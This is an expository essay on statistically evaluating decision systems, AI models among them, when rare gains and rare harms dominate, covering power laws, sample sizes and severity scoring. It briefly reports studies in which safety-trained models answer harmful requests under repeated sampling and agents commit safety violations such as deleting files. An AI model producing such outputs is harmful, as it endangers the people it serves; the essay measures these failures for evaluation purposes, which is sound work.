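# Evaluating decision systems when both benefits and harms are heavy tailed

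## Heavy tails, and why an average can misjudge a decision system

A decision system is any procedure, model or agent that repeatedly chooses actions whose outcomes someone can value. Examples include a bank's lending rule, a trading algorithm, a hospital's triage protocol and a chatbot. Evaluators usually run the system on a sample of cases, assign a value to each outcome and take the average. This average estimates the system's expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability. Careful evaluators also report a standard error, the typical distance between a sample average and the true expected value. They usually estimate it by dividing the standard deviation of the sampled values by the square root of the number of cases.

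Averaging works well when outcomes are of broadly similar size. But some systems create most of their value in a few rare cases and do most of their damage in a few others, so an average over ordinary cases is weak evidence of their overall value. Banking is a familiar example on the harm side. Taleb (2020) points out in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that the big American banks lost more money in 1982 than they had made in their whole history. Their average results over the good years before that would have made them look like sound businesses.

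### What makes a tail heavy

The tail of a distribution is the part that covers extreme values. The survival function, P(X > x), is the most convenient way to describe it. It gives the probability that an outcome X exceeds a given size x. The same tools apply to losses after a change of sign, so a loss of $400,000 becomes a harm of size 400,000. A system's extreme good outcomes form its benefit tail, and its extreme bad outcomes form its harm tail.

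A tail is heavy if its survival function falls more slowly than any exponential. Under an exponential, doubling the size squares the probability, so if one outcome in a thousand exceeds some size, only one in a million exceeds twice that size. In a heavy-tailed example of Taleb's, one person in 250 has a fortune above 2 million, one in 1,000 has more than 4 million and one in 4,000 has more than 8 million. Doubling the threshold divides the number of people above it by four, however high the threshold already is.

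That pattern is a power law. The simplest case is the Pareto distribution, where P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−α) for all x above some minimum m. The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. In Taleb's example α is 2, because doubling the fortune divides the number of people by 2². Extreme value theory, the study of record values and rare excesses, uses the shape parameter ξ (xi) instead. For a power-law tail ξ equals 1/α, so a larger ξ means a heavier tail. Tails that eventually fall faster than any power have ξ = 0, and a negative ξ means outcomes have an upper limit.

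When a total from a heavy-tailed distribution is extreme, a single extreme case usually accounts for most of it. Taleb illustrates this by comparing height with wealth. If two people picked at random have a combined height of 4.1 metres, the most likely explanation is that each is about 2.05 metres tall. If their combined wealth is $36 million, it is much more likely that one of them has nearly all of it than that each has $18 million.

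One way to compare distributions is by the share of the total that the largest 1% of cases hold. For a Pareto distribution, the formula in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives a share of 0.01^(1 − 1/α) in the notation used here (the paper's exponent equals α + 1). For a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity is normally distributed, the share depends on σ, the standard deviation of that logarithm.

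| Distribution | ξ | Share held by the largest 1% | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation one fifth of the mean | 0 | 1.5% | finite | finite |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 0 | 9% | finite | finite |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 0 | 37% | finite | finite |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 0.33 | 5% | finite | finite |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 0.50 | 10% | finite | infinite |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 0.67 | 22% | finite | infinite |
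| Pareto, α = 1.16 | 0.86 | 53% | finite | infinite |

The last row is the "80/20 rule", under which a fifth of the population holds four fifths of the wealth. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) gives the formula α = log(f)/log(f/(1 − f)) for a population whose richest fraction f holds a share 1 − f of the wealth. For f = 0.2, α is 1.16. According to Taleb, about 92% of observations in distributions of this kind lie below the true mean, so a typical case is a poor guide to the average.

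In the lognormal row with σ = 2, the largest 1% of outcomes make up more of the total than they do under a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, even though the lognormal tail eventually falls faster than any power law. Taleb warns that the lognormal behaves like a thin-tailed distribution when its variance is low and like a very heavy-tailed one when its variance is high. So an evaluator who knows that outcomes are lognormal still needs an estimate of σ to judge how much the largest outcomes matter.

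The last two columns concern moments, which are averages of powers of X. The mean is the first moment, and the variance depends on the second, the average of X². The mean of a positive quantity equals the area under its survival function, P(X > x). If that function falls as x^(−α), the area, and therefore the mean, is finite only when α is above 1. The average of X² equals the area under 2x · P(X > x), which falls as x^(1−α), so the second moment is finite only when α is above 2. In terms of the shape parameter, the mean is finite only when ξ is below 1, and the variance only when ξ is below 1/2. All moments of the normal and lognormal distributions are finite.

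When a distribution has an infinite mean, the average of any actual sample is still finite, but it can vary so much between samples that one sample's average is not a reliable guide to another's. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* estimates tail indices of about 0.8 for the intensity of wars and for solar flares, both in the infinite-mean range, and about 1.1 for the fortunes of the richest Americans. Some of these power laws are unconfirmed, according to the paper, and few real quantities follow one over their entire range. *Power-laws in economy and finance* notes that when α is below 1, a few individuals keep a fixed share of the total however large the population grows. Collecting more cases therefore does not reduce their effect on the average.

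A tail index between 1 and 2 is perhaps more likely to mislead, because the mean exists and an evaluator can reasonably want to know it. But the variance is infinite, so the textbook standard error that statistical software reports is a finite estimate of an infinite quantity.

### Why two heavy tails are harder than one

When only the benefits are heavy tailed, as for an investor who can never lose more than the stake, a short record will usually miss the largest gains, so its average will usually be too low. For an insurer who collects fixed premiums and pays unlimited claims, only the harms are heavy tailed, and the average will usually be too high. Neither can measure expected value well, but each knows the probable direction of the error and can adjust for it.

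When benefits and harms are both heavy tailed, we no longer know whether the observed average is likely to be too high or too low. The expected value is the average benefit minus the average harm, and a few cases largely determine each average. The record may lack the big gains, the big losses or both, so the likely direction of the error depends on the sizes and frequencies of rare events that nobody has measured yet. When the two averages are close together, a modest error in either can reverse the sign of the result. If both tails have α at or below 1, both averages are infinite and the expected value is undefined.

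### A system with three outcomes

In a simple example, which we'll call the three-outcome system, an ordinary decision earns $1. On average, one decision in 10,000 earns $50,000, and one in 50,000 loses $400,000. Per decision, the ordinary earnings add about $1, the rare gains add $50,000/10,000 = $5, and the rare losses subtract $400,000/50,000 = $8. The expected value per decision is 1 + 5 − 8 = −$2, so nobody should use the system for profit.

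(Strictly speaking, this system has no heavy tails. Nothing worse than −$400,000 can happen, so every moment exists. It shares with heavy-tailed systems the feature that matters here, which is that a few cases decide the total, and the arithmetic is easy. A real heavy tail is nastier, since the next loss may exceed every earlier one.)

Suppose an evaluator tests the system on 10,000 decisions, a serious trial by most standards. The expected number of losses is 0.2, and the probability of seeing none is (1 − 1/50,000)^10,000, or about 82%. A trial without a loss always shows a profit, because the worst remaining outcome is +$1. So about four times in five, an honest evaluator who makes no procedural mistakes will find that the system makes money, even though it loses money on average.

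When a trial contains no large loss, its average depends on how many large gains it contains. A trial of this size has one large gain on average. With one gain and no loss, the trial average is (50,000 + 9,999)/10,000, or about $6, and the estimated standard error is about $5. The true standard error is about $19, because more than nine tenths of the variance comes from losses that the sample does not contain. In about 30% of trials, neither rare outcome occurs. Every decision then earns exactly $1, so the average is $1 and the estimated standard error is zero.

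In the remaining 18% of trials, the average almost always has the right sign, but its size is badly wrong. A single loss lowers the average by $40, so a trial with one large gain and one loss averages −$34. No trial of 10,000 decisions can average −$2. The nearest possible averages are −$4, from seven large gains and one loss, and +$1.

Judging the system also requires a precise estimate of how often the loss occurs. The system would break even if the loss came once in about 67,000 decisions instead of once in 50,000. A trial of 10,000 decisions would contain no loss 86% of the time at that lower rate and 82% of the time at the true rate, so it can barely distinguish a system that breaks even from one that does net harm. A longer trial would help, but a reliable mean requires many more decisions than one might expect.

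### From thousands of tests to billions of uses

If the three-outcome system made only another 10,000 decisions, the evaluator's mistake would probably cost nothing, because the system would again have an 82% chance of avoiding a loss. The mistake matters when the system makes far more decisions in use than in testing. Over a billion decisions, it would produce roughly 100,000 large gains and 20,000 large losses. A net loss would be almost certain, with a 95% chance of falling within about $120 million of $2 billion.

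The gap is this wide for real AI systems. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) observes that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while language models in use process billions a day. ChatGPT received over 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, when it had about 700 million weekly users, according to the United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The number is presumably higher now, since CTV News has reported that OpenAI's products have passed a billion active users. Apple said at its September event that Siri also handles 2.5 billion requests a day (Schwartz, 2026, *Apple Says Users Make 2.5 Billion Siri Requests Daily*).

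At such volumes, even very improbable events can happen every day. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that if one query in a million leads to a harmful output, a model that answers a million queries a day produces one harmful output a day on average. At 2.5 billion queries a day, it produces an average of 2,500.

They also showed how much a small test can miss by giving 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing bank details, to five models trained to refuse them. When they took one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers per request, Llama answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once and Qwen 64%, so the two models no longer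 looked equally safe. These percentages are not rates for everyday use, because the requests were picked for being harmful. *SHARP* (2026), a study of social harms in language models, likewise found that models with similar average risk differed widely on the worst 5% of prompts.

Rare failures can be expensive as well as unsafe. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) examines models whose output runs far too long or repeats endlessly. Ordinary prompts seldom trigger this, so average-case testing does not reveal it, but each occurrence uses a disproportionate amount of computing.

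Even very large tests can miss rare failures. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers analysed about 1.3 million real conversations and replayed past conversations with new models to see how the models would respond. They do not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and they note that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a million-conversation run.

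A trial of a million decisions would reveal the three-outcome system's harm, because it would contain about 20 losses. If the loss were instead $80 million and occurred once in 10 million decisions, the expected harm would still be $8 per decision and the expected value would still be −$2. But a million-decision trial would then contain no loss about 90% of the time. The average in those trials would be around +$6, with an estimated standard error of about 50 cents, so the larger trial would make the wrong answer look more certain. At 2.5 billion decisions a day, the $80 million loss would occur an average of 250 times a day.

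The other common approach is to look for failures using prompts that testers have chosen to be difficult or adversarial. This does find rare failures, and the arithmetic above doesn't count against it. But calculating an expected value requires knowing how often a failure occurs as well as how much harm it does, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that such tests provide little evidence of how often a behaviour will occur in real use.

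The largest outcome also tends to grow with the number of uses. Among n draws from a power law with α above 1, the expected size of the largest grows in proportion to n^(1/α). With α = 1.5, the largest outcome expected in a billion uses is about 2,000 times the largest expected in 10,000 tests. For a normal distribution, the same increase moves the largest outcome from a little under 4 standard deviations above the mean to about 6. If harms follow a power law, the worst case in use may therefore be thousands of times worse than the worst case in testing.

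The best case may also be thousands of times better than the usual one, and short trials can be just as misleading about good systems. If we reverse every sign in the three-outcome system, it ordinarily loses $1, sometimes loses $50,000 and very rarely gains $400,000. Its expected value is then +$2 per decision, but 82% of trials of 10,000 decisions will show a loss.

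## Deciding what to record: decisions, benefits and harms

The values in the three-outcome system were given. A real evaluator has to determine them, and must first decide what counts as one case, what to compare it with, how long to wait for its effects and whose gains and losses to include. A poor choice here can reverse the sign of the result or remove a tail from the data entirely, and later statistical analysis cannot recover the missing tail.

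### The unit of analysis

A case can be a single action, an episode (one bounded task or conversation containing many actions) or a whole deployment over some period. Means are easy to convert between these units. The three-outcome system loses an average of $2 per decision, so if it makes 10,000 decisions a month, it loses an average of $20,000 over that month.

Tail figures don't convert this way. The worst 1% of the system's decisions lose about $800 on average, because only one in 500 of them is a $400,000 loss. The worst 1% of its months lose a little over $800,000 on average, because each of those months contains at least two such losses. A figure for "the worst 1%" is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator states the unit, such as decisions or months.

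For AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using software tools, the episode is often the natural unit. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, take one customer session as an episode, with up to T steps at which the agent could do harm. Suppose each step has the same small probability h of a harmful action, called the hazard, and the steps are independent. The agent gets through all T steps without harm with probability (1 − h)^T, so the probability of at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − h)^T. With their illustrative hazard of 0.4%, this gives:

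| Steps in the episode | Probability of at least one harmful action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 12 | 4.7% |
| 24 | 9.2% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 250 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 98% |

The probability grows almost in proportion to T at first and then levels off. (Going from 12 steps to 24 slightly less than doubles it, so Nagaraj and Lee are mistaken in describing the early growth as faster than proportional.) The expected number of harmful actions, hT, keeps growing in proportion to T and reaches 4 in an episode of 1,000 steps. For long episodes, the evaluator should therefore record how many harmful actions occurred, not just whether any did.

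Tests of single steps can make such an agent look safer than it is. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and found that 68% rely on isolated, single-turn exchanges.

### The baseline and the time window

Benefits and harms are differences from what would have happened otherwise. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) presents an economic model of AI whose reliability varies sharply between similar tasks. Gans measures the value of an AI answer against what the user would do without the AI (the user's "outside option").

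The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion of an evaluation. Suppose the three-outcome system would replace a procedure that also earns $1 on an ordinary decision, never makes a large gain, and loses $400,000 once in 40,000 decisions. The old procedure's expected value is 1 − 10 = −$9 per decision. The new system is then $2 per decision worse than doing nothing and $7 better than keeping the old procedure. Which comparison matters depends on whether it is possible to stop making these decisions.

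An evaluator can also set a separate baseline for each case. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared each path planned by self-driving software with the path an expert driver took in the same scene, to see whether the planned path added a danger. This avoids blaming the software for a dangerous road, but it misses any danger that the expert also created.

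The driving results also bear on the choice of time window. A plan's deviation from the expert's path over five seconds was a better sign of added danger than its deviation over three, because many failures become visible only once the car has committed to a lane or a junction. In lending, the delay can be years, since interest is paid from the start and a default may come much later. A short window makes any system whose benefits arrive before its harms look better than it is, and undervalues one whose harms come first, such as a research programme. It's safer to fix the window before testing and to record unresolved cases as unresolved, not as zero.

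### Separate accounts for benefits and harms

Many evaluators record one net figure per case. If a decision earns a client $500,000 and costs somebody else $490,000, they record +$10,000. That looks like a modest success, and nobody can tell from it that the decision produced an extreme benefit and an extreme harm. An evaluator who records the benefit and the harm separately keeps both amounts and can still calculate the net figure later.

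Each entry should also name who bears the effect. Suppose the operator of the three-outcome system keeps all the gains but is liable only for the first $100,000 of any loss. The expected amounts per decision are then:

| | Operator | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $6 | $0 | $6 |
| Harms | $2 | $6 | $8 |
| Net | +$4 | −$6 | −$2 |

An operator can profit from a system that does net harm. Gans warns that when other people bear the losses from errors, AI providers may rationally pursue good headline averages and spend too little on preventing rare failures. Public data often can't show how common this is. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, a database of reported incidents, lists the groups of people harmed, but Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) point out in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* that it does not link its severity ratings to those groups.

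Nagaraj and Lee divide the harm account further, into dollars lost, data exposed and compliance rules broken. They see no defensible exchange rate between these, and argue that fixing one "hides a value judgement inside a constant". They propose a separate limit for each kind of harm instead. This seems only to move the judgement, since somebody must still decide how strict each limit should be. But keeping the original units is useful in practice, because a reader who rejects the evaluator's exchange rates can substitute others.

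### Probability, severity and breadth

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the fraction they would lose and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this to AI agents:

expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful act × severity × breadth

Severity is the size of the harm after any repair, calculated as magnitude × (1 − ψ). Here ψ is the probability that someone detects the harm in time, multiplied by the probability that they can then repair it. Breadth, also called the blast radius, is the number of people, accounts or records that the act reaches. In the three-outcome system, the large loss might be $400 for each of 1,000 customers. The expected harm is then 1/50,000 × $400 × 1,000 = $8 per decision, as before.

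Breadth needs its own column because it can produce a heavy tail by itself. Even if each customer's loss is limited, a single faulty action might affect one customer or all of them.

The evaluator should record all three parts for each case, because multiplying their separate averages gives the correct expected loss only if they vary independently. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 episodes, with an attacker interfering in 3% of them. An attack raised the hazard of financial harm from 0.4% to 18% per step, cut the recoverable share from 85% to 25% and multiplied the breadth by 2.5. The product of the averages was $838 per episode, but the true expected loss was $1,775, or 2.1 times as much. Attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of episodes. The inputs are invented, so the ratio isn't an estimate for any real agent, but multiplying the averages will underestimate the loss wherever one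 cause makes harm more likely, more severe and more widespread.

### Scores that erase the tails

Accuracy, win rate and pass rate score every case as 0 or 1. The three-outcome system makes money on 99.998% of its decisions. The version with every sign reversed has an expected value of +$2 but makes money on only 0.002% of its decisions. Win rate therefore ranks the harmful system far above the beneficial one.

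No single case can move the average of n such scores by more than 1/n, so the average settles down quickly and its standard error is trustworthy. The trouble is that it estimates how often the system succeeds, which says nothing about how much the successes and failures are worth. (A cap also distorts any tail that an evaluator later fits to the scores.)

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticise agent benchmarks because accuracy counts a harmless formatting error and a deleted file equally. They tested 15 models on general-assistant and customer-service tasks, measuring consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their overall reliability score averages the first three but leaves out safety, because they consider safety violations a "tail phenomenon". They argue that averaging would obscure an agent that behaves safely 99% of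 the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

Scoring safety separately is right, but the study's safety score caps severity. The score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a high-severity violation in 1%. The two scores would be equal even if each of the second agent's violations were a thousand times as harmful. Newer models committed markedly fewer violations, and most violations were of low or medium severity. But the study used only 26 customer-service tasks, too few to reveal much about violations that occur once in thousands of tasks.

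A ceiling on scores can also hide failures among the best-scoring plans. Sun and colleagues examined 151 difficult driving scenes in which a plan earns up to 10 points for how close it is to paths that human raters had scored. They show three poor plans that earned a perfect 10. One did not yield to a cyclist when the expert driver did, one crept into a junction where the expert stayed still, and one headed for the edge of the road on a left turn. In the highest scoring band, 40% of plans added a danger compared with the expert's path.

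The ceiling only partly explains this. In the cyclist and junction scenes, the top-rated reference path had the same flaw as the plan. The replacement measure that Sun and colleagues propose is also a yes-or-no label for possible danger, so it can count bad plans but not distinguish a scraped kerb from a death.

Other scoring rules exaggerate a tail. *SWE-fficiency*, a benchmark in which AI agents try to make software run faster, averages the scores on 498 tasks with a harmonic mean, which gives low scores very large weights. According to *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026), the 10 lowest-scoring tasks carry between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight. These weights come from the formula, so a task can count as much as hundreds of others without mattering hundreds of times as much to anyone.

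### Why severity grades are not amounts

Grading harms from 1 to 5 seems a natural improvement on recording only pass or fail. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions. Levels of severity are distinguished in 36, and only 14 of those 36 give a principled reason for their levels.

Grade 4 is worse than grade 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, so an average of grades has no definite meaning. US transport agencies have a scale that does give amounts. It values an injury as a fraction of the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount people are willing to pay for small reductions in risk that would together prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation currently puts that value at $14.2 million. The fractions below are from *Crash Cost Methodology 2025*, published by the US truck-safety regulator,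 FMCSA, and the names are from guidance by the US Department of Transportation (2011).

| Grade | Injury | Fraction of a statistical life | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | 0.003 | $43,000 |
| 2 | Moderate | 0.047 | $667,000 |
| 3 | Serious | 0.105 | $1.5 million |
| 4 | Severe | 0.266 | $3.8 million |
| 5 | Critical | 0.593 | $8.4 million |
| 6 | Unsurvivable | 1 | $14.2 million |

A critical injury costs about 198 times as much as a minor one, but its severity grade is only five times as high. Suppose system A causes ten moderate injuries, and system B causes nine minor injuries and one critical one. The average grade is 2 for A and 1.4 for B, so B looks safer. But the average injury costs about $667,000 for A and $880,000 for B, so B is worse.

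The same choice determines how much the worst AI incidents matter. Giudici and colleagues count 1,166 incidents at grade 1 for direct financial harm in the MIT tracker and 10 at grade 5. If a grade-5 incident were five times as bad as a grade-1 incident, those ten would make up 4% of the two groups' combined harm. At the injury scale's ratio of 198, they would make up 63%. Nobody has shown that either ratio fits financial harm, which is a good reason to count incidents at each grade, as Giudici and colleagues do, instead of averaging the grades.

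### What is contestable about converting harms to amounts

The money values an evaluator assigns to grades also determine how heavy the tail looks. Suppose each grade is ten times rarer than the one below it. If each is worth ten times as much as the one below, the amounts roughly follow a power law with tail index α = 1. If each is worth only about three times as much, α is about 2. The value of the top grade is the largest amount that can appear in the data, unless the evaluator records actual amounts within that grade.

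The values are disputed and change over time. The US value of a statistical life was $9.1 million for 2012, and the same death now counts for 56% more, partly because of inflation. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission began valuing a child's life at twice an adult's in 2024 and dropped the rule in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. Counting life-years avoids putting a price on life but gives less weight to the deaths of older people. Evaluators also choose which costs to include. FMCSA (2026), for example, adds medical bills, lost productivity, congestion and property damage to the value of the injury.

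A conversion can also lose the tail by accident. Yu and colleagues estimate a company's yearly liability for copyright failures by GPT-4 Turbo. They multiply a benchmark failure rate of 0.6% by the share of queries that try to get around safeguards (about 1%), the chance that a failure leads to legal action (0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and damages of $31,591. The product is about $14,000, which they round to $10,000.

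But $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, which for a lognormal distribution is the median. Their high-damages figure of $2.9 million is two standard deviations higher on the same scale, which implies a σ of about 2.3 and a mean of about $400,000. If damages are lognormal, the expected liability is around $175,000 a year, and the increase comes from rare, very large awards. They offer the estimate only as a rough illustration, but this mistake is easy to make with heavy-tailed losses.

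### Reweighting benchmarks by use and stakes

Most benchmarks give each task or subject equal weight. Gans proposes weighting each domain's score by its share of real use, and giving more weight to domains where errors do more harm. In his model, tasks fall in the gaps between points of knowledge, and errors are larger in wider gaps. A benchmark that samples each gap equally understates users' average error, because more of their tasks fall in the wide gaps. If the points are scattered at random, users' average error is twice the benchmark's. This factor of two depends on the model's assumptions, and Gans does not estimate it from data.

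Weighting tasks by use alone can make a score more misleading. Suppose an assistant succeeds at 99% of emails and 90% of payments, and emails make up 95% of its tasks. Equal weights give a score of 94.5%, and weighting by use raises it to about 98.6%. If a failed email costs $1 and a failed payment costs $1,000, the expected loss is about $5 per task, nearly all of it from payments.

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Yu and colleagues multiplied the failure rates by how often such requests occur in real conversations, and estimated exposure at about one query in 90,000 for self-harm and one in 15,000 for hate or toxicity. Which problem is larger also depends on the harm per failure.

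Gans recommends reporting tail risk separately even after reweighting, because a domain's weight can reflect only its average stakes. Usage logs can supply each domain's share of use, but the average harm from a failure is much harder to obtain, since a few failures may account for most of the harm.

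## How much data an average needs

The amount of data an average needs depends largely on the size of the rare outcomes. In the three-outcome system, the large gains contribute 50,000²/10,000 = 250,000 to the variance per decision, and the large losses contribute 400,000²/50,000 = 3.2 million, for a total of about 3.45 million. The standard error of an average over n decisions is √(3.45 million/n), which falls to $1 after 3.45 million decisions. The expected value of −$2 is then two standard errors below zero, so about 2% of trials of that length would show a profit. Reducing the standard error to 10 cents requires 345 million decisions.

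An average needs more data when losses are rarer and larger, even if the expected harm stays the same. A loss of size L that costs an average of c per decision has probability c/L, so it adds about L² × c/L = cL to the variance. With the loss of $80 million once in 10 million decisions, reducing the standard error to $1 takes about 640 million decisions.

The number of losses in the trial hardly changes, though. There are about 69 in the first case and 64 in the second. An evaluator who has seen 64 independent losses of the same size knows their frequency to within about 1/√64, or 12.5%, which is $1 of the $8 expected harm. So the number of rare cases in a trial is a better guide to its precision than the number of decisions. (If the losses also vary greatly in size, even 64 may be far too few.)

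### When the variance is infinite

The square-root rule no longer holds if a tail has an index α between 1 and 2, because the variance is then infinite. *Global fluctuations in physical systems* (Clusel and Bertin, 2008) explains that the error of a total of n outcomes instead grows in proportion to n^(1/α), as the largest single outcome does. The error of the average is the total's error divided by n, so it shrinks as n^(1/α − 1). To halve it, an evaluator needs 2^(α/(α − 1)) times as much data.

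| Tail index | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it by a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, or any finite variance | 4 times | 100 times |
| 1.8 | 4.8 times | 180 times |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.2 | 64 times | 1 million times |
| 1.1 | 2,048 times | 100 billion times |

Replacing the average with a cleverer formula can't improve on this rate in general. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) gives a proof that fits systems with two tails especially well. Applied to such systems, it compares one that returns zero except for a rare gain of c with another that returns zero except for an equally rare loss of c. If the rare outcome has probability p, a sample of n cases misses it with probability (1 − p)^n. When the samples from both systems miss it, the data are identical, so any estimator must give both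 systems the same answer and be wrong about at least one. With c = $50,000 and p = 1/10,000, the expected values are +$5 and −$5, but 37% of trials of 10,000 decisions contain only zeros.

### Adding up two heavy tails

The ordinary central limit theorem says that the total of many independent outcomes with finite variance is approximately normal. A generalized version covers heavier tails. Suppose that for large x the probability of a gain above x is about c₊x^(−α₊), the probability of a harm above x is about c₋x^(−α₋), and at least one index is below 2. After suitable centring and division by n^(1/α), the total approaches a stable distribution. (Adding independent copies of a stable variable gives a variable with the same shape. The normal is the special case α = 2.) As Clusel and Bertin set out, the limit's α is the smaller of the two indices, and its skewness parameter β depends on the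 balance between the tails:

- If the indices are equal, β = (c₊ − c₋)/(c₊ + c₋).
- If the benefit tail is heavier, β = 1.
- If the harm tail is heavier, β = −1.

If the two tails have equal indices and large gains are three times as common as harms of the same size, β is 0.5. If the indices differ, the lighter tail eventually stops affecting the shape of the error, however common its moderate cases are. It still counts towards the expected value, provided that both means exist.

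When β is −1, the limit distribution lies entirely on the negative side only if α is below 1, a condition Clusel and Bertin leave out. For α between 1 and 2, the lighter side remains but decays exponentially, according to *Probability distributions generated by fractional diffusion equations* (2007). So if the harm tail is heavier, a sample average is more often modestly too high than too low, but when it is too low, the error can be enormous. In the limit, the average exceeds the true mean with probability 1/α, which is 67% at α = 1.5 and 83% at α = 1.2.

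This partly answers the earlier question of which way the average is likely to err, for an evaluator who knows which tail is heavier. But getting close to the limit can take a lot of data. With a harm index of 1.2 and a benefit index of 1.5, the benefit tail's share of the error falls only as n^(−1/6), so reducing it by a factor of ten takes a million times as much data.

With those indices, harms also become more common relative to gains as size grows. The ratio of harms above x to gains above x is proportional to x^(1.5 − 1.2) = x^0.3, so it rises about 8-fold for each thousandfold increase in size. Suppose both tails are Pareto from $1,000 upwards, and gains above $1,000 are three times as common as harms. Above about $39,000, harms and gains are equally common. Above $1 million there are 2.6 harms for every gain, and above $1 billion there are 21.

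The system still has a positive expected value because there are three gains for each harm in this tail, and the average gain is $3,000 while the average harm is $6,000. A heavier harm tail therefore isn't enough to determine whether a system is worth using, although it means nearly all of the very largest outcomes will be harms.

### Comparing sample sizes with kappa

These rates describe very large samples. For smaller ones, Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, proposes a measure called kappa (κ). Let M(n) be the average absolute distance between the total of n outcomes and its expected value. Kappa is the number that satisfies

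M(n)/M(1) = n^(1/(2 − κ)).

For a normal distribution, M(n) grows as √n, so κ is 0. If κ were 1, M(n) would grow as fast as n, and averaging would not help. A stable distribution with index α has κ = 2 − α. Taleb treats a κ above 0.15 as a sign that the normal approximation is unreliable.

Taleb then asks how many observations are needed for an average as steady as that of 30 normally distributed observations, when single observations have the same spread as measured by M(1). With α = 3, his answer is 120 for a Student t distribution, which is bell-shaped with two equal power-law tails, and 543 for a one-sided Pareto.

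Those figures seem too high. They come from a shortcut that raises 30 to the power 1/(1 − κ), whereas solving the definition for n gives the power (2 − κ)/(2(1 − κ)). With the kappas in Taleb's table, the definition gives only about 44 and 61 observations. His ranking still holds, as does his point that two distributions with the same tail index and finite variance can need different amounts of data. Much heavier tails require far more data under either formula. A Pareto with α = 1.25 needs several thousand observations to match 30 normal ones. For the 80/20 rule, Taleb's shortcut gives more than a billion and the definition a million or more.

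Even when the variance is finite, the distribution of an average can also approach the normal very slowly. The standard bound on the error of the normal approximation is proportional to ρ/√n, where ρ is the average cubed distance from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Until n is around ρ², the bound guarantees nothing. For a lognormal, ρ² is about 40 when σ is 1 and about 170,000 when σ is 2. Clusel and Bertin describe measurements of electric current through thin metal-oxide junctions, where σ was 1.84 and the total current was visibly skewed even though it was the sum of a great many local currents. For the three-outcome system, ρ² is about 41,000, and the expected number of losses in a trial of that length is less than one.

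### When the average never settles

If both tails have α of 1 or less, more data does not make the average more reliable. *Mathematical Foundations of Probability Theory* (2018) proves that the average of independent outcomes converges to a finite number if and only if the average absolute outcome is finite. Here the benefits and the harms each make that average infinite. The largest outcome grows at least as fast as the number of outcomes, so a new record can still move the average as much as early records did.

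*Stable distributions* (Janson, 2011) gives exact formulas for stable variables. At α = 1 with balanced tails, the average of n outcomes has the same distribution as a single outcome, so averaging a million cases locates the centre no more precisely than one case does. If the tails are unbalanced, the average also drifts towards the larger tail, in proportion to the logarithm of n. At α = 0.8, the average of 10,000 outcomes is ten times as spread out as a single outcome.

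No real loss is infinite, so every real mean exists, but this doesn't help much. When a power law with α below 2 stops at some maximum, Clusel and Bertin's estimate of ρ implies that the normal approximation needs roughly (maximum/minimum)^α cases, about as many as it takes to expect one outcome near the maximum. With fewer cases, the average behaves much as if there were no maximum. What to choose when no mean exists is a question for decision theory, and a longer trial won't answer it.

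### What no sample can establish

All of these results assume something about the tails. *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) shows that without such an assumption, no sample is large enough to test an expected value reliably. If a test of whether the expected value equals some number must give a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every distribution with a finite mean, then it has at most a 5% chance of detecting any other expected value, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

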